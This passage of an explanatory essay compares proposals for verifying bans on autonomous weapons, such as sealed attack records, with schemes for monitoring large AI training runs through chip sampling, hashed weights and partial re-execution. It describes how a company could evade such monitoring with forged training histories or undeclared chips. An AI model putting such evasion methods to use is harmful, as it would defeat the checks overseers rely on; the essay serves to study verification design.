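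UNIDIR wrote about testing mainly as a way for armed forces to learn whether their own weapons are predictable and whether operators understand them. Such tests could help a verification scheme only if outsiders could watch them or trust the results. In 2022, UNIDIR began work on confidence-building measures for military AI, such as exchanges of information. These measures are voluntary, and states can withhold whatever they want to hide.

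In UNIDIR's comparison of the proposals before the GGE, Anand and Puscas also do not include verification among their themes. They were comparing what states had proposed, so the omission is chiefly the states'. UNIDIR also serves governments that oppose a treaty, which may have made it awkward for the institute to design inspections for one.

### Compliance clauses in the draft texts

The 2022 proposals contained modest compliance clauses or none. Even draft Protocol VI, with its annual reports and conference, went no further than the CCW's existing protocol on mines. It did not provide for inspectors, and neither does any existing CCW protocol.

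The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft dated 18 December, has no provision for international verification, inspections or reports to other states. It would have states review their weapons, test them in realistic simulations, and review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets. States are encouraged to exchange "relevant practices" on reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, but not the results. States must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the laws of war.

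The duty to investigate internally might lead armed forces to keep records of attacks, because an investigation would need evidence. The draft does not say what the records should contain or how long to keep them, and outsiders could not request them.

The December draft would let states keep "the minimum quantity necessary" of weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, but only for training and developing countermeasures. The mine treaty has a similar exception, but its members must report each year how many mines they have kept and why. The draft requires no such reports. A limit on quantity also does little to restrict software, because a state that keeps one copy for training can install it on a whole fleet.

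The group adopted its final report in early September 2026, after late changes. A revised version circulated only on 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The head of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained in Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". Reuters reported that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules.

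The cuts removed the parts most useful for verification. The final version dropped references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Traceability usually means that people can reconstruct how a system reached a result. A duty to make weapons traceable would have been a natural basis for requiring records of each attack, even if it gave other states no access to them.

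States can still add compliance clauses during the GGE's new mandate. Anews reports that the ICRC's priorities are to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Inspectors could not tell whether a weapon is unpredictable by looking at it. They would need test results, and the state that owns the weapon would normally run the tests.

The definition in the September report may create a further difficulty. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari pointed out that such a combination may be temporary. One sensor may find the target, a computer elsewhere confirm it, and the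 nearest weapon attack. Sari thought that states might even have to review sensors and computers as parts of a weapon because they *may* contribute to an attack.

The definition depends on capability, so it would cover a drone that can attack by itself even if its crew has ordered every attack so far. Sealed records could show that the crew gave the orders but not that the drone needed them. If the components change from one attack to the next, inspectors could not identify the complete weapon in advance, so a treaty would have to specify which components must carry a glass box.

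## What later work on general AI took over

From about 2020, researchers began to ask how states could check agreements on AI, especially the training of large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. One of their methods closely resembles the sealed record of an attack. A company keeps its data, deposits hashes of it, and opens the data later if inspectors ask. The references give little evidence that this idea spread from weapons to general AI. The one documented link to Gubrud and Altmann concerns the difficulty of inspecting software, not the sealed records.

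### The citation trail

That link is Mittelsteadt's 2021 report, which cites their post twice and credits it to Gubrud alone. One note supports the statement that people often dismiss inspections of military systems as too difficult to be worthwhile, and the other supports the view that inspectors would need a weapon's entire software. For hashing, Mittelsteadt cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and general explanations of the technique. His readers would therefore see Gubrud cited only on the problem, and would have to open the post to find the proposed solution.

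Mittelsteadt also gave the subject a broader name, "AI verification", which he defined as finding out whether a country's AI complies with its treaty obligations. Those obligations could include rules on testing or safety as well as a ban on weapons. His own proposals covered only machines such as drones, and he left other kinds of rules to later researchers.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to monitor the training of large models such as Chinchilla. One sentence of the paper cites Mittelsteadt, Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* and a chapter by Thomas Reinhold as earlier discussions of whether AI arms control is feasible and desirable. Two citations thus connect Gubrud's post to Shavit's paper, but Shavit credited the method to research on "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that people who had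 trained a model could prove it was theirs. Neither Gubrud nor Altmann appears in Shavit's references.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cited neither of them, nor Mittelsteadt. Baker asked what the history of nuclear inspections implies for rules on AI training, and relied on Shavit for the technical side. One of Baker's two example rules mentions autonomous weapons but would leave them legal. It would require states to train the large models used in these weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour, which might make the weapons more reliable.

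Ideas can also spread without being cited. Mittelsteadt and Shavit both thanked Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). That report examined how AI developers can make claims that others can check, such as that a system is safe or protects privacy. It considered developers who want outsiders to believe them, whereas Shavit assumed an owner who will break the rules if the breach can stay hidden. Brundage may have passed on ideas from the weapons debate, but the acknowledgements do not record what anyone discussed.

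*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists autonomous weapons as one of several dangers, along with mass surveillance and malicious use, and counts the loss of human control over AI among the most concerning risks. For future work, it recommends hardware that resists tampering and protects the owner's privacy. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the same two qualities in a glass box, but almost any monitor designed for a secretive owner would need them, so the similarity may not reflect their influence.

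### Scharre and Lamberth's four options

Shavit and Baker both cited *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a broader study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity onwards and considered what they imply for AI. They thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible, partly because a rule of "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas". They thought states might still agree to prohibit particular uses if they could check one another's compliance.

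Later researchers on general AI saw a difficulty in verification that was familiar from the weapons debate, where an observer may see a vehicle's sensors but not its algorithm. Inspectors have solved a similar problem for nuclear missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz knew of no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour by AI in advance. Researchers are learning to interpret neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

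Scharre and Lamberth listed four ways to deal with the problem.

| Option | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive inspections | Outsiders examine the software of a weapon | The owner can update the software after they leave |
| Limits on visible features | A ban on all small armed drones, however simple | States also lose drones that nobody objects to |
| Rules on observable behaviour | How an uncrewed warship acts near other ships | An update can change the behaviour, and some uses of AI are invisible to rivals |
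| Limits on computing hardware | Control of specialised AI chips or of very large computing centres | The chips may spread, or the military may not need them |

They called inspections a "weak solution" unless states could deal with quick software updates, perhaps by monitoring software continuously or by building functions into hardware. The second option follows Cold War treaties that limited whole classes of missile because inspectors could count missiles more easily than they could tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. It also resembles the wider ban on armed uncrewed vehicles that Gubrud and Altmann had called easy to verify.

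None of the four requires evidence, after an attack, that a human ordered it. The rules on behaviour come closest, since they apply to what the machine does, regardless of its algorithm. Scharre and Lamberth compared such rules to the old restrictions on bombing cities, which regulated the use of bombers but not the bombers themselves. They noted that those restrictions collapsed in wartime, as did the limits on submarine warfare, while complete bans on a weapon have mostly lasted better. This history is evidence against any treaty that relies on rules of use alone, including one based only on sealed records. Gubrud and Altmann's wider ban on development and possession partly avoids the problem.

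Computing hardware appealed to Scharre and Lamberth because it is physical and few companies can make the most advanced chips. In 2020 the United States was able to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories there used American equipment. A treaty might use similar bottlenecks. But Scharre and Lamberth wrote that restricting specialised chips requires that states can control their spread and that the forbidden capability depends on them. They also warned that more efficient training could reduce the need for large computing centres, and that export controls can push a rival to build its own chip factories.

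*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the journal version of their study, repeated that verification is challenging for any software-based military capability but could be possible by several methods. Hardware has since become a leading candidate for verifying general AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising points at which to check developers. States could control where AI chips go, change how manufacturers design them, or both.

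### Sealing a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. A company stores these weights across the memory of many chips. As Shavit noted, training a beneficial model and training one for criminals take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and data. An inspector who walks through a data centre therefore learns little about what a model is being trained to do, just as one who looks at a drone from the outside learns little about whether it is autonomous.

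Shavit's plan therefore calls for sealing traces of the training process. Suppose a treaty forbids training large models on programs that attack computers, and a company trains a model in 60,000 steps over 60 days on 1,000 chips. The run and hashes below are invented.

| Day | Event | Evidence that inspectors hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company fixes its settings and the order of its training data, and deposits a hash of both | Hash 5d20b8f1 |
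| 23 | At a random moment, chip 317 pauses, copies its share of the weights and sends a hash of the copy to a trusted server | Hash 91c4e07b |
| 60 | The run ends, and the company deposits hashes of the full model states it saved every 1,000 steps | 60 more hashes |
| 75 | Inspectors pick chip 317 at random and examine it for tampering | Proof that the chip is the registered one |
| 80 | The company loads its files into a closed computing cluster that both sides trust | The results of the checks |

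The company keeps the copied weights, the data and the saved states until the last day. The pause on day 23 must come at a random time, because a company that knew the time could swap in the weights of a harmless model beforehand. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, makes the copy, and the chip may resume only after the server confirms that it received the hash.

On day 80 the cluster first computes the hashes again. A match shows that the company has produced the same files, as it would for the video of an attack. The company might still have deposited a false history of the training, so the cluster also repeats part of the run. Let *W_i* be the saved state after step *i*. The cluster starts from *W_i*, uses the recorded data for the next *k* steps and obtains its own state *W′_{i+k}*. It accepts the record of those steps if

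‖*W_{i+k}* − *W′_{i+k}*‖ < *ε*,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and *ε* is a small tolerance. Comparing hashes would not work here. Chips introduce tiny errors, so even an honest repetition would give slightly different weights and fail to match. If the repeated steps agree, a program searches the training data for attack code. Inspectors learn the result without seeing the data.

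Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors have to choose which segments to repeat. The example has 60 segments of 1,000 steps. If the company has falsified six of them, repeating three at random has about a 28% chance of including a false one and takes 5% of the original computing. Repeating 12 raises the chance to about 75% but takes 20%. Shavit expected companies to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

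A clever forger can do better than falsify segments at random. Researchers have constructed false training histories that passed the original proof-of-learning checks. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true history and may spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit offered partial remedies and left a reliable test to future research. For example, a company could claim that the copied weights were the random numbers with which training began, so the treaty would make it generate those numbers by a known method. The hash deposited on day 0 also helps, because the company cannot yet know which weights a chip will copy three weeks later. Forgers of attack records face the same difficulty. The day-0 hash is less useful when a model generates its training data as it learns, because nobody can specify those data in advance.

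Inspectors can rely on random samples of chips, using the same formula as for random audits of attacks. The share of chips used in a forbidden run replaces the share of unlawful attacks, and the share of those chips that hold a copy from the run replaces the chance of recognising a breach.

In one of Shavit's examples, a country has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run uses 314 of them for a year. Each chip saves a copy of its weights about once every ten days, so about 95% of the 314 hold a copy after a month. Inspectors would need 771 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. A run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would need ten such chips, and detecting it would take about 24,300 checks. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of the larger size worldwide, assuming ten million faster chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects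 civilian nuclear plants, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### The same ideas in two settings

The weapons proposals and Shavit's plan have three ideas in common.

| Idea | Autonomous weapons | Training of large models |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the data and deposits a hash | Video and commands from an attack | Weights, settings and training data |
| Inspectors check a process or a use | Whether a human ordered this attack | How a company trained this model |
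| Inspection covers a limited part | The subsystem that releases the weapon | A sample of chips, and files inside a closed cluster |

The first idea is the closest match, and even the recording devices are similar. Gubrud and Altmann wanted glass boxes of openly known design. Shavit recommended that chipmakers publish the design of the component that protects a chip's records, so that a rival state could look for back doors. However, a hash is an obvious choice for any computer scientist who wants to prove later what a file contained without showing it now, so two groups could easily have reached this solution independently, and the citations suggest that they did.

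The two designs differ more on the second idea than the table shows. Inspectors cannot learn what a weapon could do from sealed attack records, whereas Shavit used the history of a training run partly to assess capability. Once the cluster holds the finished model, inspectors can also test it, and a treaty could forbid models that score above a certain level, for example at breaking into computers. If Altmann's forecast is right, a weapon's owner would never allow an equivalent test of its targeting software.

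Limited inspection predates both debates. Baker recounts that under the New START treaty, American and Russian hosts opened the front of a missile for inspectors but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. Mittelsteadt's closed zones and Shavit's cluster apply much the same principle to software. More recently, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses enclosures of different sizes and ways for both sides to check the hardware and code used in verification.

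Even a narrow inspection involves a conflict between proof and secrecy. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, each additional assurance may reveal something of strategic value, while revealing less leaves doubts that opponents of a treaty can exploit. AI can worsen this conflict because better analysis detects more violations but also extracts more secrets from the same data. For example, a program might use the times of sealed attack records to infer when a drone unit changes shifts or prepares an offensive. A state that agreed to disclose those times might regret it a few years later, as analysis improves.

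### Attacks and training runs

An attack is a single event with an accountable commander and operator, so a one-minute record can include everything that matters about the order. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and many engineers adjust it along the way. No single order makes the training lawful, so Shavit's plan has no counterpart to the video of an operator's hands or the commander's identity code. Inspectors have to judge what happens during training, which requires far more data and a definition of a dangerous model.

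The proof required is also different. A state that releases an attack record is trying to show that a human gave an order, while a company under a training treaty has to show that it did not carry out a forbidden run. Shavit proposed that owners account for what their chips were doing, so that the lawful runs together would leave no computing capacity for a secret one. Outsiders also have less evidence of a violation. An unlawful drone attack leaves victims and wreckage that may prompt an inquiry, but a model trained in breach of the rules may look like any other until somebody misuses it.

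Large training runs give inspectors one great advantage, because somebody has to house and power the chips. As of 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make the necessary chips. An international body could count the chips as they leave those factories and record each buyer. Most buyers run data centres, which already keep inventories. Altmann's treaty organization would have no such starting point, because a program that turns a remotely operated drone into an autonomous weapon fits on a memory card and needs no data centre.

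Shavit acknowledged that the plan does not cover small models that people can train on a few consumer graphics cards, and gave image recognition for terrorists' drones as an example of the harm such models can do. The plan also cannot track a finished model, which anyone with a copy can run on ordinary hardware. So even if states adopted the plan in full, it would not detect the software at issue in most of the weapons debate. It might help with a large model that commands many weapons at once, if a treaty regulated how states train such models.

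### Undeclared drones and undeclared chips

Just as a state can evade sealed attack records by using unregistered drones, a company can evade Shavit's plan by using chips that inspectors do not know about. The formula for random checks depends on a complete list of chips. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. Owners also use the same chips for other purposes, such as climate modelling. Shavit wrote that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring until there is a reliable way to tell such work from training.

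Baker found the same weakness in the early nuclear inspections. The IAEA's standard agreements concentrated on the sites that states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of them. Inspectors learned of it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. According to experts Baker cites, one of the negotiators' assumptions was that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites. Gubrud and Altmann gave intelligence agencies much the same task for unregistered weapons, so their scheme could fail in the same way.

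States responded by giving the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared sites, and Baker knew of no major failure under the strengthened system. Baker therefore advised states to start with a modest system for AI, provided they could extend it quickly later. The voluntary exchange of sealed records that Altmann suggested could be a similar start for autonomous weapons.

The nuclear remedy would be hard to copy, however. Uranium enrichment releases distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at some distance from a plant, and Baker saw no obvious equivalent for AI. Monitoring the supply of chips offers a partial substitute for large training runs. But small drones use parts mass-produced for other products, so inspectors looking for an unregistered fleet would still depend on informants, intelligence and captured wrecks.
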